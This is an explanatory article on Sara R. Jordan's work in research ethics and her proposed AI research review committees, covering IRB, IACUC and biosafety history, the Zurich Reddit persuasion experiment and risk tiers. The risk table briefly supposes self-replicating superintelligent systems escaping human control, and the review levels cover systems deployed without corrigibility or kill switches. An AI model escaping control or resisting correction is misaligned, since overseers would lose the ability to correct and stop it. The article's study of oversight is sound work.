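# Sara R. Jordan on Ethics Review and Governance of AI Research

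## Sara R. Jordan's career and early work on research ethics

Sara R. Jordan is a scholar of research ethics and public administration. In *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, published in October 2019, Jordan (2019) proposed a new kind of review board, the AI research review committee (AIRC), to judge the ethics and risks of a research project before it starts. Each institution doing AI research would have an AIRC, and a federal committee (the F-AIRC) would review the riskiest projects. Sorting projects into four risk groups would help determine which ones those were. Jordan argued that earlier calls for ethical oversight of AI had left out the practical details of who would sit on a committee, what it would review and whether it could stop anything.

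### Career

Jordan studied at Texas A&M University and the University of South Florida. According to her staff biography at the Future of Privacy Forum, she was in the Department of Politics and Public Administration at the University of Hong Kong from 2007 to 2013 and at Virginia Tech from 2014 to 2020. At Virginia Tech she chaired the Center for Public Administration and Policy, where she taught ethics, statistics and global governance, according to her Forrester conference speaker page. Some of her work is under the name Sara Mattingly-Jordan, which the database trade magazine DBTA used when it listed her as a speaker in 2018.

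Her first sustained work on AI was for the IEEE, a professional body for engineers that also writes technical standards. She was vice chair of the standards committee of its society on the social implications of technology, and she led the committee that compiled a glossary for its AI ethics project. For *A Glossary for Discussion of Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Jordan, Day and Ingram (2017) took terms that IEEE working groups had nominated and searched journals from 1970 onward for the most cited or the broadest definitions. They set out the definitions in separate columns for ordinary language, computing, engineering, government and social science, and philosophy. The fields differed widely. In one computing definition, an agent is any autonomous decision-making entity, while in the social-science column it is someone who carries out tasks for a principal. Some cells contain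 only a request for suggestions. The compilers chose not to favor any one field's definitions. That was probably wise for a glossary, but a review board with members from several fields has to agree on what its terms mean.

In 2020 Jordan moved to the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank on data privacy. FPF announced her as policy counsel in *FPF Welcomes New Staff to Focus on Artificial Intelligence and Mobility*, hiring her to lead its efforts to create an ethical review process for research projects. She later became senior researcher for AI and ethics. She had left by 23 March 2022, when Priv8 Podcast's *Data Ethics and AI's Impact on Society with Dr. Sara R. Jordan* introduced her as FPF's former senior researcher. She wrote the 2019 paper, which FPF published, while she was a professor at Virginia Tech.

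### The three review boards behind her proposal

The AIRC borrows parts from three kinds of board that already exist in the United States. These boards differ in what they protect and how they came about. Jordan spends roughly half of her 2019 paper on their history because she thinks people who propose "an IRB for AI" seldom know it.

An Institutional Review Board (IRB) reviews research on human subjects. A few such committees existed at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) before the Second World War, for high-risk work such as cancer studies. Jordan names three events that turned this rare practice into a public demand. The Nuremberg Code, a response to crimes that Nazi and Japanese officials had committed in the name of research, made voluntary consent essential. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki followed in 1964 (her paper also gives 1948, which is wrong). In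 1966, the physician Henry Beecher described medical experiments that had put patients at undue risk, mostly without telling them.

GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), an audit for members of the US Senate, gives the official history of how a scandal made review compulsory. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study at Tuskegee to record the natural course of syphilis in African American men. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but nobody offered it to the infected men until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972. Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, which required applicants for federal health funding to set up an institutional review board (IRB) if their biomedical or behavioral research involved people. A national commission was to work out the principles behind the rules.

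The commission's Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles. Respect for persons means that people decide for themselves whether to take part, and that those with less autonomy, such as prisoners, get extra protection. Beneficence means minimizing harm and maximizing benefit. Justice concerns who carries the burden of research, so researchers shouldn't pick a group because it is easy to reach. The report had no legal force of its own, but the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) used it as the foundation when it rewrote its regulations in 1981, according to HHS's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects ('Common Rule')*. Fifteen departments and agencies adopted the same text in 1991, which is why it is called the Common Rule, as HHS's *What Regulations Protect Research Participants?* explains. The agencies revised it in 2017.

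Under these rules, an IRB has at least five members of varied backgrounds, including someone from outside the institution, and members may not review projects in which they have a conflict of interest. The board checks that the researchers have minimized risks, chosen subjects fairly and given them enough information to consent. It can approve a project, require changes or reject it, and researchers may not enroll anyone until it approves. The level of review depends on the risk. If a study could do more harm than daily life or a routine medical examination, a majority of the board must review it at a meeting with at least one nonscientist present, and the board must review it again at least once a year. A single experienced member may review a safer study. Some kinds of study, such as anonymous surveys, are exempt.

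The board's reach is also limited. The Common Rule applies only to "research", meaning systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, and HHS enforces it only for studies that it supports or that an institution voluntarily places under the rule. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for studies of drugs and medical devices, regardless of who funds them.

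An institution binds itself to these rules through an assurance, a formal commitment to HHS that it will follow them. Jordan values assurances highly because she thinks they give the public a reason to believe that research is as safe in one place as in another. The audit evidence supports a weaker claim, that an assurance tells the public who made a promise and to whom. In 2009, GAO investigators invented a medical device and got one of three commercial IRBs to approve a study of it. They also invented an IRB and registered it with the HHS office in charge, which has since added a notice to its website that neither registration nor an assurance means it has judged a board competent. The government seldom checks whether institutions keep their promises. The HHS office aims for three or four routine inspections a year and the FDA manages about 133, but neither agency has worked out how to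 measure whether IRBs protect anyone.

A separate board, the Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC), reviews research on animals. Jordan traces its origin to a long tradition of public anger at vivisection rather than to a single scandal. That anger rose again in 1966, when *Life* magazine likened animal research facilities to concentration camps. Veterinarians in Chicago had already organized review boards between 1960 and 1963 and written a guide to laboratory animal care. Congress passed the Animal Welfare Act in 1966, and federal agencies built the committee system on it. Researchers must show that they cannot do the study without animals, that they will use as few animals as possible, and that they will cause as little suffering as possible (the "three Rs" of replace, reduce, and refine). Like an IRB, the committee is based at the institution and decides whether a project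 may go ahead.

The IACUC is distinctive in including a veterinarian. Animals can't consent or complain, so the committee has a member whose profession is their welfare and who has a real say over housing, pain relief and surgery. Jordan also finds that accreditation, in which an outside body inspects and certifies a program, is more powerful and reaches more widely in animal research than in research on humans, though she concedes that it may not improve the animals' conditions.

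In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried that they might make something dangerous that they couldn't contain. In 1974 leading researchers called for a voluntary moratorium on such work. The third board, the Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC), was part of what replaced the moratorium. An IBC has at least five members who together understand recombinant DNA, and at least two must come from outside the institution. If the institution does large-scale or high-containment work, its biosafety officer must also sit on the committee.

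Of the three, the IBC has the most finely graded powers. Biologists sort organisms and toxins into four risk groups, and NIH guidelines sort experiments into six levels of review. Buying genetically modified rodents is generally exempt. A researcher who creates them by making a heritable change to a rodent's genome only has to notify the committee when the work starts, provided the lowest level of containment is enough. Testing modified microbes on whole animals at a higher level of containment requires approval first. At the highest level of review, giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need against it requires approval from both the IBC and the director of NIH. Until April 2019, a national panel, the 15-member Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, also held public hearings on projects that a local committee or NIH thought needed more scrutiny. NIH then turned it into a body with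 the broader job of discussing new technologies. Many IBCs also review dual-use research, which is legitimate work whose results someone could use to cause serious harm.

Jordan counted 11,913 registered IRBs on 1 September 2019, along with 1,152 IACUCs in the United States and 1,362 IBCs. GAO found only about 2,300 IRBs based in the United States, run by about 1,800 organizations, and NCURA Magazine, a periodical for research administrators, reports that nearly 5,000 institutions register at least one IRB. Foreign boards probably explain much of the gap between Jordan's count and GAO's, since GAO excluded them and Jordan's IRB figure, unlike her IACUC figure, doesn't separate them from American ones. GAO's count is therefore a safer estimate of the number of American IRBs.

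### Should public-administration research be exempt?

Before she proposed a new board for AI, Jordan argued in the journal *Accountability in Research* in 2014 that much public-administration research should not go through normal IRB review. She hoped this change would reduce the cost of reviewing minimal-risk studies and the open disdain that some social scientists had for the boards.

Jordan argued by analogy with quality-improvement studies, which don't normally need IRB review. In one such study, a hospital might try out a checklist on its own wards to see whether infections fall. Researchers who study how public agencies manage their staff, how productive they are, or who uses a program are also trying to find out how to make a service better. The two kinds of research also share some history, because the movement to "reinvent government" had adopted quality-improvement ideas such as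 total quality management. Jordan concluded that much applied research on public services shouldn't need IRB review either.

This was also partly tactical. The Common Rule already exempted studies of public benefit and service programs. Jordan wanted to restate that exemption in the language of quality improvement, which she thought might be more comfortable for boards anxious to show that they comply with the rules. She supplied a checklist that researchers could use to identify their own studies as quality improvement and not "research as such".

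The most serious problem with the analogy is that quality improvement escapes review because it isn't research in the regulatory sense. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 12-1* excludes work that wasn't designed to produce generalizable knowledge, even if it later contributes some. A city that times the queue at its permit office in order to shorten it therefore falls outside the definition. A professor who surveys managers in 200 cities to test a theory of management is doing research, even though the professor and the city both want better public services. Much academic public administration resembles the professor's survey, so the analogy doesn't apply to it.

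Current guidance mostly supports this objection, with some differences over publication. Edgewood, a college in Wisconsin, relays the federal position that the rules may apply when a quality project also has a research purpose. *How to Determine if a Project Is Human Subjects Research* warns that a project begun for internal use may need review before publication if its results prove generalizable, which is stricter than Michigan State's reading. NIH's *QA QI vs. Research* (2026) says that an intention to publish doesn't by itself trigger review, as long as the publication makes clear that it reports quality improvement. Jordan's argument therefore still holds for evaluations that an agency would have wanted anyway. The older exemption doesn't cover much of the rest, because the wording reproduced by the University of Memphis limits it to projects that department or agency heads run or approve,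 and a professor working alone may not have that approval.

One problem with the checklist is that it asks the person who would benefit from skipping review to decide whether review is necessary. *Encountering Your IRB 2.0*, a guide for political scientists, describes a similar proposal, which federal regulators considered in 2015, to let researchers determine for themselves whether their work was exempt. But under the guidance that GAO cited in 2023, after the Common Rule was revised, someone other than the investigator should still make that decision.

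Jordan was also working on low risk as a ground for exemption, which might be a better one than a resemblance to hospital projects. Biomedical research can injure people physically, while a survey or an interview is more likely to hurt them through what it reveals. She and a colleague knew of no published study that compared the likelihood and size of the two kinds of harm. She was developing a scale for these informational risks, modeled on an existing method for grading the physical risks of common medical procedures.

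### Do journals ask about ethics approval?

In her other early project, Jordan worked with Kim Quaile Hill, a political scientist at Texas A&M. They asked in 2012 whether political science journals require authors to show that a review board had approved their work on human subjects. They wrote to the editors of 112 journals that political scientists rate highly and got 48 usable replies, or 43 percent. Seventeen of the 48 required a plan for sharing data, but only six required a statement about human-subjects approval or about standards for reporting opinion polls.

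Prestige made little difference to whether journals required proof of human-subjects approval. Among 19 leading journals, 11 percent required it. So did 11 percent of the 19 journals that belonged to the Committee on Publication Ethics, a body that sets standards for editors, though one might have expected more of them. The rate was 36 percent among journals covering the whole discipline, but there were only 11 of these. Jordan and Hill acknowledged that the replies were not a random sample. They worried that a journal that requires data sharing but never asks about approval may help to circulate unethically collected data.

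Jordan and Hill's companion article, *Editors' Perceptions of Ethical and Managerial Problems in Political Science Journals*, reported that these editors were less worried about ethical problems than editors in the clinical and natural sciences were. This is weak reassurance, because an editor who doesn't ask about ethics approval is unlikely to find out that it's missing.

In a study dated 2014, Jordan and P. W. Gray examined how often articles in the top five public administration journals reported ethics approval and funding from 2000 to 2012. They read abstracts to find studies that had gathered data from people, then searched those articles for terms such as "IRB", "ethic" and "committee". If the search found nothing, they closely read the methods section, notes and acknowledgments. An author and an assistant each ran the same searches. They interpreted "approval" broadly so as not to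 penalize British, European or Asian authors for not using American terms. They also counted the participants in each study in a further sample of 176 articles from 2000 and 2010, but could not determine the number for seven articles. Jordan and Gray recommended that more articles report approval, for the sake of replication, the field's reputation and vulnerable people.

Jordan wanted more reporting of ethics approval and, at about the same time, less ethics review. These positions are compatible because an author can report that a study was exempt, or fell outside the rules, as easily as that a board approved it. Likewise, a missing statement doesn't prove that a study missed review. Jordan's own articles reported their review status. Her survey with Hill includes a note that the Texas A&M board approved it and waived written consent. Her study with Gray states that they sought no approval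 because they recorded no identifiable data on individuals.

Later studies also found little discussion of ethics. Wessels and Visagie (2015), in *The eligibility of Public Administration research for ethics review*, analyzed two international journals and found that 60 percent of the articles involved human participants directly or indirectly, but few discussed ethics. Some journals have since raised their requirements. According to the American Political Science Association's *Research Ethics and Transparency*, its journal *PS*, which had carried the Jordan and Hill companion article, now expects all authors to meet the association's principles for research on human subjects. But *Do ethics matter to researchers?*, which covers five leading politics journals from 2014 to 2021, found that articles still seldom mentioned ethics, and that those that did tended to cite IRB approval without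 discussing the substantive ethical issues. This is a problem for Jordan's remedy, since authors can meet a journal's requirement to report approval without discussing those issues.

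## Why existing boards fall short, and the committee Jordan proposed for AI

Jordan thinks it isn't enough to send AI research to the IRBs that universities already have. She argues that IRBs leave out harms to society, that AI researchers can wrong people before any reviewable research begins, that vague risk categories lead boards to different decisions, and that the revised Common Rule doesn't deal with the use of data for AI. She gave some of these reasons in the 2019 paper and the rest in *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Review in a Soft Law Environment* (Jordan, 2021), where she asked whether AI review boards could work without legal backing.

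### The case against relying on IRBs

In Jordan's view, every review board assumes that researchers can neutralize a risk by putting the right controls in place at the start. Boards therefore consider only risks that someone can identify beforehand and manage from outside. They don't review harms to later generations, to people who aren't in the study or to society in general, because those harms don't meet these conditions.

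The US regulations support her conclusion but point to a simpler explanation, which is that regulators deliberately left these harms out, whether or not a board could have managed them. Under the approval criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017), a board weighs "risks to subjects", not risks to other people. The board also "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. Both provisions were still in force in June 2026. Suppose a university team uses volunteers' phone records to train a model that predicts who will default on a loan. An IRB can ask whether the records are safe, but it can't consider what will happen to other people when a bank later turns them down for loans.

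Boards may, however, count the importance of the knowledge a study may produce as a benefit. SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health secretary, criticized this asymmetry in its 2022 recommendations, *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research*. It expected most IRBs to conclude that they can't protect against group harms, such as profiling or the reinforcement of existing bias.

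The ban on considering long-range effects has a good reason behind it. If boards could reject a study because of what a government might do with the findings, they could suppress research they found politically unwelcome, and they have no special skill in forecasting. Jordan also complains of scope creep. Boards that began with clinical research took on social research without much guidance, and critics accuse them of policing new methods and the wording of consent forms. But these are objections to widening the remit of IRBs, and another body could take on the wider questions, as Stanford's Ethics and Society Review does. According to Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*, trained staff sort the proposals, and faculty panelists decide which ones need deeper consideration and discuss those with the researchers. Stanford's approach is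 probably the best example of how universities can adapt what they have, but it adds a second body, which supports much of Jordan's point.

Jordan argues that, even before any AI research starts, researchers who build a dataset to test a new algorithm may wrong the people whose data they include. She calls these wrongs "dignitary harms". Using someone's face in a dataset without asking might be one, even if that person never loses money or a job as a result. Running new software over an existing dataset can also threaten people's privacy. So she asks where review should begin.

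Existing rules cover some of this work, since SACHRP says that collecting data counts as research if it is part of the research proposal. The larger gap concerns data collected for another purpose, such as medical records or social media posts. That collection isn't research, and the later use is often exempt because the data are publicly available or because the researchers record them in a form that doesn't readily identify anyone. SACHRP concluded that much AI research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective". It expected that even boards that review such projects would class the risk as minimal and waive consent. Jordan is right that people can go unprotected, but the exemptions explain this better than the timing of review does. Starting review earlier wouldn't help much unless regulators also narrowed the exemptions.

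Jordan argues that IRBs can make vastly different demands because their categories of risk aren't specific. She expects this to be a particular problem in AI because its researchers are so unevenly distributed across states and countries. The Common Rule does leave a lot to judgment. For example, it defines minimal risk by reference to daily life, and board members may disagree about how much algorithmic profiling daily life includes. Since January 2020, a federally supported project at several American sites has generally had to rely on a single IRB. This addresses inconsistency within a project, but not between similar projects at two universities. Some variation is also intentional, since the regulators wanted boards to be sensitive to community attitudes.

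Jordan notes that the revision of the Common Rule took almost three years and still didn't address the use of data for AI. This is slightly unfair to the regulators, who extended the definition of a human subject to people about whom researchers *generate* identifiable private information. That matters when researchers use software to infer someone's health or politics from other data. The regulators also required agencies to re-examine what counts as identifiable within a year and at least every four years after that, and allowed them to change their interpretation through guidance. In October 2022 SACHRP called the re-examination "overdue". Someone who opposes a new board could still argue that better guidance would close much of the gap, and SACHRP's own recommendations were mostly for guidance and for ways to hear from groups that AI research is likely to affect. But SACHRP also thought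 many foreseeable harms extend well beyond any one institution and would be better handled federally, which supports Jordan's national committee more than her local ones.

Jordan also contributed to *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups. The paper adds that much AI research is privately funded, which puts it outside the federal rules, and that exemptions for quality assurance could cover a lot of corporate work. The second point is in tension with her 2014 argument that researchers in public administration should make more use of the quality-improvement route. The Partnership thought that extending IRBs to AI would take substantial regulation and resources. It concentrated on what researchers, their managers and publishers could do about risky papers, and didn't recommend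 a new board.

Institutions could make smaller changes to their existing boards. An IRB may invite AI specialists as non-voting advisers, and an institution can appoint one as a full member. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes ethics committees as a primary way many companies and universities already assess ethical risks. *Why we do not need to reinvent the wheel*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, urges the technology industry to learn from IRBs and from disclosure review boards, which check data for confidentiality before release. These changes would improve the review of studies that IRBs already cover, but they wouldn't extend review to projects with no human subjects in the legal sense, for which Jordan's case is strong.

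### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder. They randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In one, a language model received only the post. In another, it also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which a second model had inferred from the author's posting history. In the third, the researchers used a model they had trained on comments that had changed people's minds. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black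 Lives Matter, among others. The researchers say they checked every comment for harm.

In April 2024 the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences received a project on whether AI could reduce political polarization, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Swissinfo reports that only one of the project's four studies involved AI bots. The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and told the participants nothing. The committee's advice wasn't legally binding, and a university spokesperson told Ho (2025), a Washington Post reporter, that the researchers were responsible for conducting the project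 and publishing the results. Their draft paper nevertheless said that the committee had approved the study.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. The university also told the moderators that the risks were minimal, that the insights were important and that blocking publication was outside its purview. It later told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The ethics committees planned a stricter review process for future studies, according to Retraction Watch.

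This case supports only part of Jordan's argument, because the failure in Zurich was mainly a lack of binding authority, which ordinary IRBs already have over the research they cover. The committee spotted the two main problems, consent and the platform's rules, before the first comment appeared, but it could not reject the study. A US IRB can reject a study that falls under the Common Rule, or suspend one that ignores the board's conditions. The researchers could not have used the exemption for harmless behavioral experiments, because it covers deception only when people agree beforehand that researchers may mislead them. A US board might still have waived consent, since the researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible.

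The experiment better supports Jordan's point about harm to people outside a study. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. A loss of trust would affect every member, including those who never encountered a fake account, but an IRB that weighs risks to subjects would look mainly at those who did. Even for them, the university's appeal to minimal risk doesn't settle the matter. The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst, in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), says that participants must know about a study's risks even when they are low.

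### What the new committee would judge

Jordan's AIRC would decide what risks a particular AI project poses to human well-being, animals, the natural environment and national security infrastructure. She wants it to answer narrow questions about how likely harm is and what kind. She doesn't want it to assess whether a project is technically feasible, criticize research methods, settle disputes about the overall value of AI research, or review basic research with only a hypothetical connection to AI.

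Most of these limits sensibly guard against scope creep, but the one on methods goes too far. A badly designed experiment exposes people to risk for nothing, which is why IRBs must check that procedures are consistent with sound research design. An AIRC might not have been allowed to ask for a better justification of the approach, as the Zurich committee did.

Jordan takes three things from IRBs. The AIRC would have a short statement of principles like the Belmont Report, so that committees with different procedures still reason from the same starting points. Institutions would give assurances to a government office and not merely register their committees. A public registry, modeled on those for clinical trials, would list each project's location, duration and funding. Jordan argues that companies could register projects without exposing trade secrets, since drug companies register their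 trials and still protect their proprietary interests. A more basic limitation of a registry is that the people affected have to know to look. The Zurich team had preregistered its study, but neither Reddit nor the moderators knew about it in advance.

Jordan borrows the role of the veterinarian from the committees that review animal research. Her "robot veterinarians" would be experts who work directly on AI systems throughout their life cycle, and they would have real power on the committee. The comparison fits their technical knowledge but not their loyalties. A veterinarian is there to protect the animal from the experiment, while an AI expert would mostly be there to protect people from the system, and may share the professional interests of the researchers under review. Jordan also suggests that AI could eventually help review AI research, once someone has programmed it with the new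 statement of principles.

The biosafety committees supply ways to handle dangerous work: defined categories of experiment, safety levels, a route to a national committee and review of dual-use research. Jordan's dual-use examples include upgrades to existing weapons, implants that alter soldiers' cognitive readiness, and systems for watching or constraining people, even those that developers first intend for ordinary policing. She would prefer the F-AIRC to review these. The definition she quotes from the federal dual-use policy covers only life-sciences research, so most of her examples would need a new rule, although she writes as though they would already trigger the policy.

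### Members, officials and paperwork

An AIRC would have at least seven human members with expertise in designing and programming AI, including at least one community member from outside the institution. That minimum is larger than an IRB's or an IBC's, but one outsider among seven is a smaller share than the two among five on the smallest permitted IBC. Jordan doesn't explicitly require an ethicist, a lawyer or a social scientist, which is surprising for a committee that would judge harm to society.

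Jordan would also add a member to speak "for" AI as its capabilities increase. At first this would be a person, in the way that veterinarians or animal-rights activists speak for animals. If AI became autonomous enough, she thinks committees would be ethically obliged to include AI systems themselves, as representatives of the affected community. But animals can suffer, whereas it's an open question whether an AI system has any interests to represent. Her statement of the committee's purpose mentions risks to people, animals, the environment and national security, but not to AI, so the new member would speak for a party whose welfare the committee had no instruction to consider. A seat for someone who explains how a system might behave would be easier to defend.

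Each institution would name an official to accept the committee's legal obligations on its behalf. Professional staff would keep minutes, schedule reviews and track amendments. The committee would work with the institution's IRB, IACUC and IBC when a project involved people, animals or biological hazards. Jordan does not settle how to pay for this, but mentions research overheads and review fees as possibilities.

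Researchers would submit a protocol form with at least the following information:

- the research team and its expertise
- the systems the project will produce and any participants who will interact with them
- expected risks and benefits, both to the team and to the relevant community
- how long the project will last and where it will run
- network access and cybersecurity measures
- ties to industry and other conflicts of interest
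- plans for releasing the results
- a declaration about dual use, or an assurance about import and export rules

The questions about network access and release are useful additions, because software can spread from a laboratory in ways that an interview study can't. The form's most important omission is the source of the training data. Jordan argued in 2021 that harm can begin with the dataset, yet researchers could complete her 2019 form without saying whose data they used or how they got them. Since the list is a minimum, a committee could easily add a question about this.

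### Why she chose the biosafety committee

Jordan considers the IBC the best model because, of the three boards, it deals with the most uncertain science. Early biologists didn't know how altered organisms would replicate or what traits they might acquire. She sees a parallel in AI systems that might copy undesirable traits or unintentionally change other systems. Her 2021 article adds that scientists themselves started the IBC system, that the research crossed disciplines, and that neither scientists nor the public could govern it satisfactorily alone. Review began locally, and sufficiently serious concerns went to national officials. The review structures changed as scientists came to understand the risks better.

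The parallel is weaker for containment. A biosafety officer can inspect the room where a dangerous microbe is kept, and the microbe will be much the same next year. Anyone with the files can copy an AI model, and its risks may depend on what users connect it to long after the committee has approved it. A single review at the start would therefore be less effective for AI than for a microbe. Containment before release may still be possible, and Jordan does ask about network access.

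Jordan doubts that one national body could handle the number and range of projects, so the F-AIRC would review only those that a local committee judged serious enough to refer. It would need explicit authorization from Congress and links to defense experts and the national laboratories where some AI research might take place. She says that it would function like NExTRAC, the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee at NIH. But her design depends on regular review of individual projects, which NIH had dropped six months before her paper appeared, when it turned the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee into NExTRAC, so the older committee is the real precedent. National hearings may be most useful while a field is new and its risks are poorly understood, so the end of that committee needn't count against her proposal. It does suggest that an F-AIRC should have a way to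 hand work back to local committees.

### The hazards she concedes

Jordan warns that rigid review board procedures can limit researchers' freedom and add time and cost to their grants, and that well-meaning institutions can get into trouble when they let compliance with one rule slip. Attempts to get around the rules have led to politicized boards, members chosen to produce narrow thinking, and capture by powerful interests. Expertise has sometimes ended up with the people who govern the boards rather than with the boards themselves.

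Her design does little to prevent capture. A single outsider among seven members is a weak check, particularly at an institution that depends on AI companies for money or computing power. Researchers would have to declare their conflicts of interest, but her list of minimum procedures has no conflict-of-interest rule for committee members. The Common Rule has one for IRB members.

She also warns that boards without enough resources, investigative powers or a proper appeals process frustrate researchers, some of whom deliberately break the rules. Yet her minimum procedures don't include an appeals process. IRBs have at least a modest version, since a board that rejects a study must give its reasons and let the investigator respond. Jordan also says the committees may have too little power to enforce their decisions if the agency behind them is too weak.

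Jordan leaves the question of liability to future legal and ethical research. She asks who "wears the orange jumpsuit", meaning when an institution's official could face a fine or jail for approving a harmful project or failing to send it to the national committee. Overlapping boards make this harder to answer, because an AIRC and an IRB might each have approved part of the same study. If a system that learns or acts autonomously causes the harm, the researcher, the official and the board may each deny being "really" responsible. An institution would want an answer before it asked anyone to sign the assurance.

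## How the committee would sort projects by risk

Software that can copy itself across a network needs more scrutiny than a robot vacuum cleaner. Jordan therefore has researchers sort their projects in two steps, both adapted from biosafety. They first place the system in one of four risk groups according to the harm it could do. The group and the kind of experiment then determine who must review the project.

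### Severity, prevention and remedy

Biologists assess a microbe by how easily it causes disease, how it spreads, how long it survives in the environment and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. Jordan reduces these criteria to how severe the harm is, whether anyone can prevent it and whether anyone can treat it. Two equally harmful microbes can belong in different groups if doctors have a cure for only one of them.

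By the same logic, an AI system can change groups even if the system itself stays the same. Suppose doctors lose the ability to diagnose patients because they rely on software, and hospitals then find that a month of unaided practice each year restores it. The software would then be less of a concern. This is an attractive feature of the scheme because it gives developers a reason to work on remedies.

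Jordan wrote one set of groups for AI programs and another for autonomous systems, such as vehicles and robots. The vehicle levels in her examples come from the US road safety agency.

| Group | AI programs | Autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No threat to the decision-making capacity or welfare of people or animals. *Example: software that predicts how players will perform and adjusts a game.* | No threat to the decision-making capacity or welfare of people or animals. *Example: robot vacuum cleaners.* |
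| 2 | Limited interference with people's decision-making capacity and welfare, or with animals' health and safety, unless someone takes preventive or corrective steps in time. *Examples: autocorrect that weakens people's grammar; diagnostic software that leaves doctors less able to diagnose without it.* | Some users may come to depend on the system, but well-developed ways to prevent or correct this are readily accessible. *Example: Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but need a person ready to take over.* |
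| 3 | Significant interference with people's decision-making capacity, welfare or self-concept, or with animals' health, safety or species integrity. Developers should build countermeasures alongside the system. *Example: AI that bonds emotionally with people, as in the film "AI".* | Some users are likely to become dependent and may lose their self-concept. Ways to prevent or correct this exist, perhaps only in an early form, and developers should work on them alongside the system. *Example: Level 4 cars, which can drive without a person on standby.* |
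| 4 | Irreparable interference with human capacities and self-concept, or with animal welfare and species integrity, where countermeasures are a distant prospect. *Example: superintelligent systems that copy themselves and escape human control.* | Irreparable interference with people's ability to decide or function, including total dependence, where remedies are unknown or a distant prospect. *Example: fully autonomous humanoid robots.* |

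### Harms that don't fit the groups

Most of these definitions concern what people lose when they rely on a machine. Jordan worries that diagnostic software will cause doctors to lose their skill, though a patient might worry more about a wrong diagnosis. She ranks cars by how dependent their users may become, not by how often they crash. A delivery robot that sometimes knocks people over couldn't go in group 1, because it would threaten their welfare. But it wouldn't fit the other three groups for autonomous systems either, because those are defined by dependence or lost abilities.

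Cyberattacks fit poorly for a similar reason. An agent that shut down a hospital's computers would affect people's welfare, so a committee could stretch the AI groups to cover it. But the definitions would give the committee little help in choosing between groups 2 and 4, because they don't cover how many people a system harms or what infrastructure it damages. This is odd, since Jordan's statement of the committee's purpose includes risks to the natural environment and national security infrastructure. Her provision for dual-use research fills part of the gap.

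The risk groups fit persuasion research better. The Zurich researchers used AI-written comments to try to change people's minds without telling them, which is a fairly literal form of interference with decision-making.

Jordan's criteria can also conflict. Her definitions pair more severe harms with scarcer remedies, so a system that could do terrible damage but has a well-tested remedy doesn't clearly belong in any group. If a committee went by her examples, it would put a humanoid robot that only folds laundry in the top group with self-replicating superintelligence, although it is hard to see how such a robot would make anyone totally dependent.

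### The six levels of review

Jordan's levels of review follow the six that NIH uses for recombinant DNA experiments. The table lists them from lightest to heaviest, and "AS" stands for autonomous systems.

| What the project needs | Risk groups | Jordan's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it is exempt | None named | Teaching demonstrations on contained or non-networked systems; buying commercial AI to study its characteristics or to teach with it |
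| Notice to the AIRC before work starts | AI 1, AS 1 | Reverse engineering an existing system in a course or laboratory when the outcome is uncertain |
| AIRC approval before work starts | AI 2, AS 2 | Early tests of autonomous consumer goods, or of algorithms that respond to signs of stress, with no direct interaction with people or animals |
| Approval from the AIRC and an IRB or IACUC, and advice from the F-AIRC, before people enroll or animals meet the system | AI 2 and 3, AS 3 | Pilot studies of autonomous consumer goods or self-correcting algorithms with healthy volunteers in a controlled setting |
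| AIRC review and F-AIRC advice, including on containment or remedies; possibly IRB or IBC review | AI 3, AS 3 | Releasing a self-replicating or self-correcting system into a minimally controlled network, or among people outside a research setting; studies of new self-driving technology in ordinary traffic; tests of "kill switches" in mature systems |
| Full review by both the AIRC and the F-AIRC | AI 3 and 4, AS 3 and 4 | Deploying a system without corrigibility (the capacity for people to correct it) or several independent kill switches |

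AI group 3 and autonomous-systems group 3 each appear at three levels, so researchers can't tell from the group alone which review to expect. The level must also depend on the setting. On the most sensible reading, a group 3 system goes to the F-AIRC for advice before volunteers try it in a laboratory. If researchers want to release it into the world, the advice also covers containment. If nobody can reliably stop it, the project needs full review by both committees.

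Jordan doesn't state this reading explicitly, and her wording allows others. The missing kill switch could be a separate trigger for full review, whatever group the project is in, in which case a national committee would have to review a vacuum cleaner with a single off button.

Jordan also leaves it unclear whether the F-AIRC could stop a project. At the NIH level that corresponds to full review, the local committee and the NIH director must both approve the experiment. Jordan writes only that both of her committees would "review" such a project. Since she says elsewhere that boards fail when they lack enforcement powers, she probably meant approval.

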